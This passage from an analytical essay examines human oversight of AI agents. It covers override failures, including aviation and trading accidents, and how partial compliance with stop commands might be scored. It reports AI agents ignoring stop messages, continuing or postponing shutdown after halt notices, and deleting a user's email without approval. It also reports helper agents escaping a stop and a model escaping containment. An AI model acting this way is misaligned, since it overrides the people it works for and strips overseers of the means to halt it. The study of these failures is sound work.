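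In run 1, the overseer lacked epistemic access until record 400. Article 14(4) might not have helped, because it covers understanding a system's output but never mentions its input, and the fact that record 212 was the only copy concerned the input. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* criticises the article for this omission. In run 2, the overseer lacked causal power because their stop command was a "pseudo-option", something that only seems to influence the system, like a button with a broken wire. The overseer is therefore not responsible for records 401 to 1,000, and deserves no credit for how well they turned out.

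All four conditions come in degrees, and the degree required depends on the setting. This is sensible for a definition that has to cover both factory robots and admissions software, but it leaves courts and standards bodies to decide the hardest question, which is how much is enough. It also means an overseer could meet every condition to some extent and still have very little effect.

### How much the overseer contributes

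Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way of measuring that effect. They distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties that an organisation gives someone, from *causal responsibility*, that person's actual contribution to what happens. Their measure of the second is

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

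$Z$ is the action that the person and the machine end up taking, and $Y$ is everything the machine detected, concluded and recommended. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, our uncertainty about the action in bits. $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $Y$. The model contains no other source of noise, so this remaining uncertainty comes from the human. The result is 0 if $Y$ fully determines the action and 1 if knowing $Y$ doesn't reduce our uncertainty about it.

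Suppose a checking program advises an overseer before each write in the record job. Half of the time it recommends going ahead and half of the time it recommends holding back, and the overseer makes every final decision. If the overseer departs from each kind of advice 5% of the time, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit and

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = -0.05 \log_2 0.05 - 0.95 \log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29$$

If they depart from it only 1% of the time, the figure falls to 0.08. On paper, the overseer decides everything in both cases.

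Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who has the final say on whether to engage. The operator and the machine observe different features, and the operator knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best use of its advice. The operator's share depends mainly on each one's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell targets from non-targets. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20%, and when it is more than three times, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% when both are good at telling targets from non-targets and 60% to 80% when both are poor at it.

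The operator's share of responsibility is larger when the machine is set to weigh mistakes differently than the operator would. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10% when their evidence thresholds for engaging are similar, but between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. The operator then has a good reason to overrule the machine despite its greater sensitivity, because its threshold reflects different values.

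The same operator would get a perfect score in the earlier table of four agents, since the weapon engages when they tell it to and holds back when they don't. That table uses mutual information with randomly chosen commands, which measures what the operator could do. Douer and Meyer's measure instead uses the decisions the operator actually makes, which mostly follow the machine's advice.

For this reason, a low score is weak evidence that an overseer lacks control. An overseer who carefully checks every recommendation and agrees because each one is right scores 0, even though they would have caught a mistake. An overseer who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, because the machine's advice doesn't help predict the decision. The measure does support Douer and Meyer's main point that a human given an important function may still contribute little to the result. A company that relies on such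 a person to prevent disasters should check whether they actually do so.

### Whom people blame

An overseer with a large role but little influence can be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The overseer similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

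Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, see this risk for ordinary users of AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Better agents may make this harder, since people stop looking closely at a system that is nearly always right. They recommend that companies assign oversight only to people who get the time, training and authority to do it.

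Overseers may blame themselves, too. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving one, two, four or all six available, depending on the group. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

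Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. Feelings of responsibility did not detectably differ among those three groups. Participants with a choice also felt a stronger causal link between themselves and the crash, although no participant could have prevented it.

Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. But nothing participants chose could have prevented the crash they were rating. They had reason to think otherwise, since their choices had mattered nine times before. The result still shows that people can feel responsible for something they had no power to prevent, as long as there is a second button on the screen. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices.

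Onlookers are no more reliable. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read short stories in which a person and an AI both played a part in hacking bank accounts. They then rated how much each had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings for four versions of the story, each with 54 to 86 participants.

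| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to hack banks, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it decides to hack banks | 51 | 80 |
| An AI tells a person to hack banks, and they do | 84 | 56 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and they decide to hack banks | 93 | 27 |

People reasonably put more weight on whoever chose the crime, as a court might. But they also rated humans higher than AIs for the same contribution. A person who only said "make money" scored 51, while an AI that gave the same instruction scored 27.

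The user's causal rating also changed when the user's contribution stayed the same. In another version of the "make money" story, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same instruction, but the user's rating fell from 51 to 25. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating, even though the user in that version left the AI unsupervised. If a description of the software can halve someone's apparent causal role, public blame is a poor measure of how much control that person had. Carro and Lagnado aimed only to describe common sense, but they note that courts often rely on it when deciding what caused a harm.

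### Moral luck

Blame also depends on how things turn out. Suppose two overseers run the record job at different companies. They watch equally closely, see the same worrying sign and send a stop at record 400, and both agents halt at once. The only copy of a customer's data was record 212 at the first company and record 812 at the second. The first overseer has to explain to the customer why their data are gone, while the second gets thanked for a quick reaction.

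Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used the term *moral luck* for cases like this, when people deserve or receive different moral judgements because of something they didn't control. Psychologists have found a related *outcome bias*: people rate the same decision worse when they know it ended badly. The two overseers had equal control over their agents and lacked the same information, and neither had chosen where the only copy would be.

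Baum and colleagues think answerability can limit how much luck matters. On their view, people are answerable for the activities within their role whether or not things go well, so both overseers should explain why they saw nothing until record 400 and why nobody had made a backup. Luck can still affect whether the explanation leads to justification, excuse or blame. It also plays a part earlier, because people who write an agent's instructions in advance may be lucky or unlucky in which situations they thought to cover.

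This approach has a practical advantage over waiting for harm. An employer who questions only the first overseer will fix the job at one company but leave the same fault at the second, where the overseer has just been praised for their work.

### Whether responsibility is evidence of control

If moral responsibility requires causal power, we can validly infer an overseer's control from their responsibility, but the inference is no use as a test of control. On the definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, we can't establish that an overseer was responsible for what an agent did without first checking whether they could have changed it, and by then we already know whether they had control.

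Some signs of responsibility are easier to observe, but they are unreliable because they don't require this check. A job description states who has the duty to oversee an agent. A guilty conscience or a public outcry shows whom people hold responsible, and the drone and bank experiments show that both can fail to match a person's actual influence.

Strict answerability is even weaker evidence of control, because it doesn't require control at the time of the harm. If the agent in run 2 had damaged records after ignoring the stop, the company might well owe its customers an answer, since it could have tested the agent before deploying it. But that wouldn't mean anyone there could have stopped the agent at record 400. Strict answerability helps ensure that somebody explains a failure, but it can't be used to tell a failure under control from a loss of control.

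Making people answerable can still help create control. Someone who expects to answer for the record job has a good reason to insist on backups and on the authority to use them. But making people answerable can also weaken control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* warns that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, even when they should.

An overseer's answers are most useful as evidence when someone asks for them before a run. A manager could ask the overseer what would make them send a stop, which mistakes nobody could undo, and what the agent would do on receiving the command. If the overseer in run 1 didn't know whether any record was an only copy, the manager would have learned that before the agent overwrote anything. The overseer in run 2 could have answered the last question confidently and been wrong. To check that answer, someone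 has to send a stop while the agent still has work to do.

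## Overrides that take effect and still fail

A test like that can show that an agent stops when someone tells it to, but not that stopping will help. In run 1, the agent halted at once, which spared 600 records, but the customer still lost their data. This is an *unsuccessful override*, one that changes the later states without preventing the bad outcome. The four accounts of control differ on such cases.

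### From command to outcome

Four things have to happen for an override to prevent harm:

1. The command reaches the agent.
2. The agent takes it up, meaning that it acts differently because of the command.
3. The later states differ from those in the comparison run.
4. The outcome differs too.

The chain can break at any of these links. A network fault might keep a stop from arriving. In run 2 the stop arrived, but the agent ignored it. An agent might also halt while helper programs it started earlier finish the job, leaving the database as it would have been without the stop. In run 1, only the last link broke.

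The fault can lie somewhere other than the link that breaks. In their engineering method, Barrett and colleagues look for faults in each part of a control loop: the controller, the actuator that carries out its commands, the process under control, the sensor and any delays between them. In run 1 the problem was in sensing, because the overseer saw nothing worrying until record 400. The agent carried out the command perfectly, so improving its response to commands would not have saved record 212.

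The early links are also much easier to check. A log can show that a stop arrived and that the agent halted, but checking the other two links requires a comparison run. An overseer who relies on logs may therefore believe that an override succeeded when it only took effect.

### The point of no return

Run 1 is a simple case because the damage came before the stop. But an override can be too late even when the thing it is meant to protect is still intact.

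Suppose the agent in the record job sends its writes ahead, so that five more always reach the database after a stop. The overseer sends a stop after record 400, and the only copy of a customer's data is in record 403. The job needs five steps to halt and reaches the harm in three. If $t$ is the last record overwritten before the stop, $d$ is the number of writes that still go through and $k$ is the position of the only copy, the stop saves the copy only if

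$$t + d < k$$

| Stop sent after record | Last record overwritten | Record 403 | Records spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 | 402 | Survives | 598 |
| 398 | 403 | Lost | 597 |
| 400 | 405 | Lost | 595 |

From record 398 on, a stop comes too late to save record 403. Until the agent overwrites that record, anyone who inspected the database would still find the customer's data in place, and the agent would begin to halt as soon as it received a stop. The overseer has lost control over record 403 but not over the job as a whole, since a stop after record 400 would still spare 595 records.

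The delay here is mechanical, unlike that of an agent that chooses to finish something before it obeys. Its length also depends on how the overseer intervenes. If the overseer could cut the database connection so that only one more write went through, $d$ would be 1, and they could save the copy as late as record 401. So a harm can be past the point of no return for one kind of intervention but not for another. In the household simulations of Zhang and colleagues, some runs reached states from which even an expert who took over could not rescue the task.

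The overseer's reaction time also matters. If the agent overwrites 20 records while the overseer reads a warning and decides what to do, the warning has to appear by record 377 for an ordinary stop to save record 403. A faster decision could save up to 20 records, compared with at most five for a faster stop command.

### How aviation separates the two

Aviation accident investigators have long had to distinguish aircraft that nobody could control from aircraft that pilots flew into the ground. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), maintained by an industry safety team and the UN's aviation agency, sorts accidents and incidents into broad categories, including separate ones for *loss of control in flight* and *controlled flight into terrain*.

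ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation 1.3.0.12 VL for AttrID* (2013), a list of codes for accident databases, defines controlled flight into terrain as a collision or near collision in flight with terrain, water or an obstacle "without indication of loss of control". Typically, the crew don't realise how close the ground is. If a warning sounds in the last few seconds and they pull up, the nose rises as it should, but the aircraft still hits the ground because it has too little distance left to climb.

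Loss of control in flight covers losing control of the aircraft or deviating from the intended flight path. *Loss of control in flight*, published by Thailand's aviation authority (CAAT), describes it as "an extreme manifestation of a deviation from intended flight path". This definition doesn't require a collision. Belcastro and Foster of NASA cite an analysis of accidents between 1988 and 2004, which found that 80% of loss-of-control accidents under the US rules for scheduled airlines involved at least one death. The other 20% killed nobody, even though the analysis covered only events serious enough to count as accidents.

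The official wording is partly circular because it defines loss of control as a loss of aircraft control. In 2004, James Wilborn of Boeing and John Foster of NASA proposed an alternative, the Quantitative Loss-of-Control Criteria, which define the condition using five parameters, according to the pilot-training company APS. Such criteria describe what the aircraft is doing, not the resulting damage, so an analyst can apply them to a flight that lands safely. Wilborn and Foster also identified a "critical window" of time in six representative scenarios, which APS cites to show how much a pilot's reaction time can matter.

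No equivalent pair of categories is in common use for AI agents. If an incident database had them, run 1 would belong with the aircraft that hit the mountain under full control, and run 2 with the flights that went out of control and landed safely.

### Lion Air 610: overrides that did not last

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight second by second. An automatic function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. One of the aircraft's two sensors read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down although the nose was not too high.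 The pilots had to override MCAS much as an overseer overrides an AI agent, although MCAS was not one.

They could do so with switches on their control wheels, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. The stabiliser's position, or *trim*, is measured in units, and lower settings push the nose further down. At one point MCAS ran for six seconds and brought the trim to 4.67 units. The captain then trimmed the nose up for eight seconds in total, which brought the trim to 6.27. Five seconds later, MCAS started again. Its designers had programmed it to restart if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after a pilot's input, because they assumed pilots would fully correct the trim each time.

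After the final flap retraction, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The trim moved in response to both. For more than five minutes, the captain's inputs usually lasted at least as long as the MCAS activation before them, and the aircraft stayed at around 5,000 feet.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer had been busy with a checklist. The trim stood at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated.

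| Local time | MCAS trimmed down for about | First officer trimmed up for | Lowest trim reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

In total, MCAS pushed the nose down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. He was also pulling on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force. His last trim input came eight seconds before the recording ended, when the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

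Without the pilots' inputs, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed several minutes earlier. Whether the overrides succeeded depends on which outcome is used to judge them, since the aircraft was still flying at 6:30 but the passengers did not reach their destination.

The crew did have a more lasting override. Two cut-out switches next to the thrust levers could disconnect power from the trim motor. The previous day, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They used those switches, trimmed with a hand-turned wheel and reached Jakarta. MCAS was not covered in either crew's manuals or training, and the earlier crew left the switches out of their written report of the problems.

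Even the cut-out switches can be used too late. The crew also used them before the second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. Disconnecting the motor stopped MCAS from doing anything further but didn't undo what it had already done. According to *NTSB Summary*, an account of a US investigators' report on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, this left the aircraft out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. The recording shows two nose-up electric inputs as someone set the switches back to normal. Five seconds later, the automatic trim pushed the nose down again.

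Something similar could easily happen with an AI agent. Suppose a scheduling program restarts the record job whenever it has been idle for five minutes. The overseer sends a stop, the agent halts, and five minutes later it is overwriting records again. The overseer could repeat this all afternoon, and the agent would halt every time. But each stop would only control whether the agent worked during the next five minutes. To control whether it finished the job, the overseer would have to switch off the scheduler.

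### Knight Capital: an override in the wrong direction

An override can also make things worse. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

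Knight had written new code for the router, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, so the flag still activated it on the server without the new code. A change in 2005 had also disabled the part that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. The router sent out millions of smaller orders for 212 customer orders, which led to trades in more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

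While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders with the flag activated it there too. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem" but didn't estimate how much of the loss resulted from it.

Knight's servers did exactly what the staff told them to do, unlike an agent that does the opposite of what its overseer says. The staff were mistaken about what would happen as a result. Chin and colleagues list bad timing and ineffective placement among the ways an intervention can fail, and Knight's staff intervened on the seven servers that had been working properly.

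A better option was to disconnect the router from the market, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance about when to do this. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

### Control of what, when and by whom

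In all these cases, the person who intervened controlled something, but not the thing that mattered most.

| Intervention | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at record 400 in run 1 | How many more records the agent overwrote | Whether record 212 survived |
| Stop after record 400 with five writes on their way | Whether the agent overwrote records 406 to 1,000 | Whether record 403 survived |
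| Nose-up trim on Lion Air 610 | The trim for the next few seconds | Whether MCAS activated again |
| Removing Knight's new code | Which code the seven servers ran | Whether the number of unwanted orders fell |

A claim of control therefore has to name a variable and a time, and sometimes who is in control. Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative to a person or group, and to a level, since someone can lose control of a detail and still control what they care about. The reverse happened on Lion Air 610, where the pilots could move the trim but in the end could not keep the aircraft in the air. The captain had held the altitude with the same switches that the first officer used less effectively a minute later, so examining the switches alone would not explain the difference.

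### How the four accounts judge these cases

If we judge control by harm, all of these cases are losses of control. That is sensible for a crash or a $460 million loss, but it puts run 1 in the same class as an agent that ignores its overseer. Chin and colleagues' goal-based standard is more precise. By that standard, the captain of Lion Air 610 could reliably correct the trim but knew of no reliable way to complete the flight.

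On the permission account, only one of the two real disasters involved a loss of control. Boeing had designed MCAS to push the nose down when the sensor showed a high angle, and to do so again after a pilot's correction if the reading stayed high, so it did only what its designers had authorised. Even if a pilot's nose-up input withdrew that permission, as a stop does for an agent, the design gave it back five seconds later. Knight's router, however, exceeded a limit. Its unmatched trades went into an account with a $2 million limit on its total positions. Because no automated control enforced that limit, the router could keep trading past it, and the firm ended up holding positions worth billions. On the permission account, Knight had lost control before its staff touched the seven servers, and their mistake only increased the damage.

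The permission account implies that nobody lost control of the aircraft in which 189 people died, even though it kept reversing its pilots' commands. This conclusion is hard to accept, but it follows because the problem lay in what the designers had authorised. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

On the causal account, each intervention gave some control over its immediate target. Control over the harm depends on what else the person could still have done. The Lion Air captain could have used the cut-out switches, which would have worked at least while the trim was still near normal, and Knight's staff could have disconnected the router. So on this account, both had more control over the outcome than they used. This seems to overstate their control, because neither knew enough to choose the right option.

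The responsibility account better describes what they lacked. The pilots had causal power but lacked the knowledge to use it well, because nobody had told them that MCAS existed. On this account, the people who can answer for the crash include those who designed and certified MCAS and those who omitted the cut-out switches from the previous flight's report. (KNKT assigns no blame, since its reports exist only to improve safety.) At Knight, the SEC held the firm responsible and pointed out that a written rule requiring a second person to check the new code could have prevented the incident. But an investigator still has to know that the cut-out switches worked before deciding whether better training would have saved the aircraft.

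### When an override never helps

These cases suggest a serious objection to the causal account, because an override that never prevents harm does not seem to give real control. Suppose a company's overseer sends an agent 20 stops in a year. The agent halts immediately each time, but by then it has always destroyed the data that the stop was supposed to protect. The state effects are large, yet the company's customers would be right to feel misled if it told them that its agents were under control.

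The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that affecting the agent's state is enough to control everything. But a defender of the causal account can agree that this overseer has no control over data loss, since the customers lose the same data whether or not the overseer sends a stop. The overseer controls only how long the agent keeps working. The pattern of failures is good evidence that the overseer cannot affect the data loss.

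A single failure is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, where the only copy could be any of the 1,000 records, a stop at record 400 saves it 60% of the time. So even when the arrangement works as well as it ever did, the stop fails 40% of the time. Five failures in a row would have about a 1% chance of happening, and ten in a row about 0.01%. By then, it would be reasonable to conclude that the overseer's chance of saving the copy is lower than 60%, perhaps because the only copies tend to be near the start of the database.

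These figures apply only if someone also counts the successful stops, which go unreported because the record stays where it was. Failed stops lead to customer complaints and incident reports, so an overseer who sends 100 stops and saves 60 copies may leave 40 incident reports and no evidence of the 60 successes.

It also matters what each override failed to do. Most of the 34 nose-up inputs on Lion Air 610 helped keep the aircraft flying, but they repeatedly failed to stop MCAS from activating again. After the first few reversals, there was already good evidence that the trim switches could not prevent this. A crew who knew what was reversing their inputs could have given up on those switches with several minutes to spare.

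The objection still has some force because people can choose a variable afterward that makes them look in control. Throughout those 45 minutes, Knight could truthfully have claimed to control which code ran on its servers. A company that wants to claim control over data loss should have to name that outcome before the run and then report how many of its stops came early enough to prevent it.

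## Partial and delayed compliance

Even when a stop comes early enough, an agent may obey it late or only in part. In run 3 of the record job, the overseer sent a stop after record 400 and the agent halted at record 700. The stop could have spared 600 records, and it spared 300. A simple score is the share of the possible effect that the stop achieved:

$$s = \frac{p - N}{p - 400} = \frac{1000 - 700}{1000 - 400} = 0.5$$

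As in the original equations, $p$ is the record at which the agent would have finished if left alone, and $N$ is the number of records it overwrote. The score is only an illustration, but it gives sensible results in the simplest cases. Run 1 scores 1 because the agent halted at once, and run 2 scores 0. Run 4 has no score because the agent had no work left for the stop to prevent, so the formula gives 0/0.

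### Choosing what to count

Suppose record 650 was the only one the company could not replace, and the agent overwrote it after being told to stop but before it halted. The score would still be 0.5, even though the company could have restored all 300 of the records that the stop spared.

One possible fix is to weight each record by how hard it would be to undo the damage. The table gives an ordinary record a weight of 1 and the irreplaceable one a weight of 1,000. It also shows the delay as the number of further actions and as the time to halt, for an agent that overwrites ten records a second. The agent halts at record 700 in every row.

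| Job | Share spared | Weighted share | Further actions | Time to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, irreplaceable record at 650 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 300 | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 records, irreplaceable record at 850 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 300 | 30 seconds |
| 10,000 records, irreplaceable record at 650 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 300 | 30 seconds |

In the first two rows, weighting shows much better what the company lost. But the agent behaved identically in both, so the weighted score is no better than the outcome itself for judging how well an agent obeys. In the last row, the company loses its irreplaceable record and the score is still high, because the job is so long that thousands of ordinary records outweigh it. Someone has to choose the weights, and a weight of 1,000 was too low for this job.

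The unweighted share also rises with the length of the job, but it is useful as a probability. If the irreplaceable record is equally likely to be any of records 401 to 1,000, the share of 0.5 is the chance that the agent halts in time to save it.

Further actions and time to halt don't depend on the length of the job, so they are better for comparing agents. But a count of actions gives checking a disk the same weight as emptying a database, since an agent can do either with a single command. Time to halt suits harms that grow steadily, such as an agent flooding a website with requests, but it can penalise a careful agent that finishes writing a file because stopping halfway might corrupt it. Munirathinam, who tested halt notices, also wrote a standard for them. Under it, an agent may complete the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, but may not continue because its task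 is unfinished. By that standard, the agent in run 3 could have finished the record it was working on, but should not have gone on to another 299.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

A real case from February 2026 is harder to score because the user's attempts to intervene had different effects. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email when it began deleting messages without her approval. She wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone" (Fortune, 2026).

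She first intervened before anything went wrong, when she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but told it "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software summarised the agent's context, and the summary left out the instruction.

She then tried to stop the agent by message. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts, including a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which included a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

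Finally, she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all the relevant processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Intervention | Effect on the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to wait for approval | Worked on the test inbox but lapsed on the real one | Yue's account |
| Stop messages from a phone | None visible | Yue's screenshots |
| Killing the processes on the Mac mini | Ended the run | Yue's account |

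The screenshots don't show why the messages failed. The software may not have passed them to the model while it was busy, or the model may have read them and carried on. A more obedient model would fix only the second problem.

Almost everything known about the incident comes from Yue. Krebs on Security (2026) separates what she recounted from what her screenshots contain, which is mainly her orders to stop. Her explanation of the lost instruction fits the Tencent experiments on summarised context, but nobody else seems to have confirmed it. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent trying to delete emails, while the summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, labelled as AI-generated, describes it deleting hundreds. One of the agent's comments proposed to "trash EVERYTHING" older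 than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. If it only moved messages to the trash, Yue could probably have restored them, so a score weighted by irreversibility would rate the incident as much less severe than a count of deleted emails would.

Between 6:01 and 6:03, Yue had no apparent control over whether the agent deleted the next message, but she could still decide whether it would be running a few minutes later, because she was close enough to reach the computer. Saying only that "control was lost" misses this difference. With the same agent and the same inbox, she would have had no working way to stop it if she had been on a train. Her control depended on how long she took to reach a stop that worked, and trying to stop it by message first delayed her.

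### What agents do after a halt notice

Munirathinam measured this more systematically in experiments from June 2026. In the server checks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on after the halt notice in all 40 runs. They acknowledged the notice in the 20 runs where it came as a message in the conversation, but never in the 20 where it came in the output of a command.

On average, these agents ran another 2.5 commands after the notice, which was roughly all the work they had left. The agent in run 3 took 300 further actions but gave up half of its remaining work, whereas these agents gave up none. A count of further actions is therefore misleading without the number that the agent would have taken without the stop.

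Munirathinam describes agents that finished the check, wrote their summary and only then mentioned the halt, sometimes with an apology. Munirathinam acknowledges that a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish an agent that is winding down from one that disregards the notice. The agents in these runs showed little sign of winding down, because they did about as much as they would have done without the notice.

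Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of the 20 runs that included the notice (80%), but the sample is small, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. It was clearly responding to the notice, because it completed the job in all ten runs without one.

The program that cut agents off at the halt signal was bound to stop all 120 runs, because the agent never got another turn. When agents doing the same task could decide for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100. In the 92 runs that continued, the agents took 195 further actions, or about two per run.

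Most of these models are old: GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Newer models do much better in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, at least when they can verify who sent the request. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply with at most 0.3% of shutdown requests in each of the three settings. The wording of the request still made a difference for some models. In the sessions recorded from developers, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 6.1% of requests overall but 18.2% of those that simply asked it to stop. Across the seven models, a notice that the task had been cancelled caused the fewest failures in every setting, perhaps because it left the agent with nothing worth finishing.

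Some failures to comply look more like delay than refusal. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In the developers' sessions, 70.5% of non-compliant replies explicitly postponed or refused the shutdown. In 18.5%, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. This seems more like a selection error than resistance. On the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to comply just issued their next command, so an overseer watching only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

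On the programming benchmark, agents resisted more as they got closer to finishing, with non-compliance rising from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end. This pattern didn't hold on the command-line tasks, where non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

These rates don't measure how long an agent takes to stop. Biyani and colleagues scored the agent's reply to a single request, plus one further reply if it checked the signature. They blocked any commands it proposed. An agent that asked for ten seconds to save its work counts as a failure, just like one that would never have stopped. The researchers also caution that a reply agreeing to stop doesn't establish that the process would have shut down permanently.

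### Stops that miss part of the system

An agent can also stop immediately while its work continues elsewhere. Suppose the agent in the record job had divided the last 600 records equally among three helper agents, and the stop reached only two of them. The third would overwrite its 200 records, so the stop would spare 400 of 600 and score 0.67, which is better than run 3. But in run 3, nothing kept running after record 700. If the helper's job was to clean up new records as they arrived, it could still be overwriting them the following week, and a score calculated on the day of the stop would not include those records.

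Carey and Everitt count a shutdown as complete only if any sub-agents have shut down too. By their definition, the stop that reached only two of the three helpers failed, even though it spared 400 records. There is good reason to be this strict, since a single surviving helper might be able to restart the others.

How an agent learns to treat shutdown affects what kind of helpers it creates. Utility indifference compensates the agent for a shutdown, so the agent plans as if no shutdown request will come and has no reason to make sure that its helpers would obey one. Carey and Everitt compare this with *causal indifference*, a method from Jessica Taylor. Under that method, the agent plans both for a request and for no request, but ignores its own influence on which occurs. Helpers that kept working after a request would lower its reward, so it has a reason not to create them.

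The problem is harder when different organisations control different parts of the system. *The Law of Stop* criticises the idea that stopping is a single act that switches a machine off, because activity stopped at one point may continue elsewhere. In July 2026, around 700 OpenAI agents took part in the breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it had no way to halt them.

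### OpenAI's 35-second limit

Companies can at least build a shared mechanism for stopping the agents they run themselves. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

The system doesn't rely on the agent to obey. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the system takes effect when a job next requests output from a model. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if not. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay, which comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for output until service returns.

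Refusing output should also cut off helpers whose requests belong to the same job. But it would not by itself stop an ordinary script that the agent has already started or a helper that runs on another company's model, because neither needs further output from the agent's model. What a job can reach in the first place therefore matters too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, among the company's defences during research.

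The agent in run 3 took 30 seconds to halt, so it would meet a 35-second limit. But that limit covers only the time after someone has decided to intervene. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm before the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. At ten records a second, an agent could overwrite 350 records in 35 seconds and 18,000 in 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that in one September run, an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

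### Whether anything short of certainty is control

Carey and Everitt see little value in partial scores because, they argue, any requirement weaker than certain obedience would leave "no guarantee that the human is in proper control".

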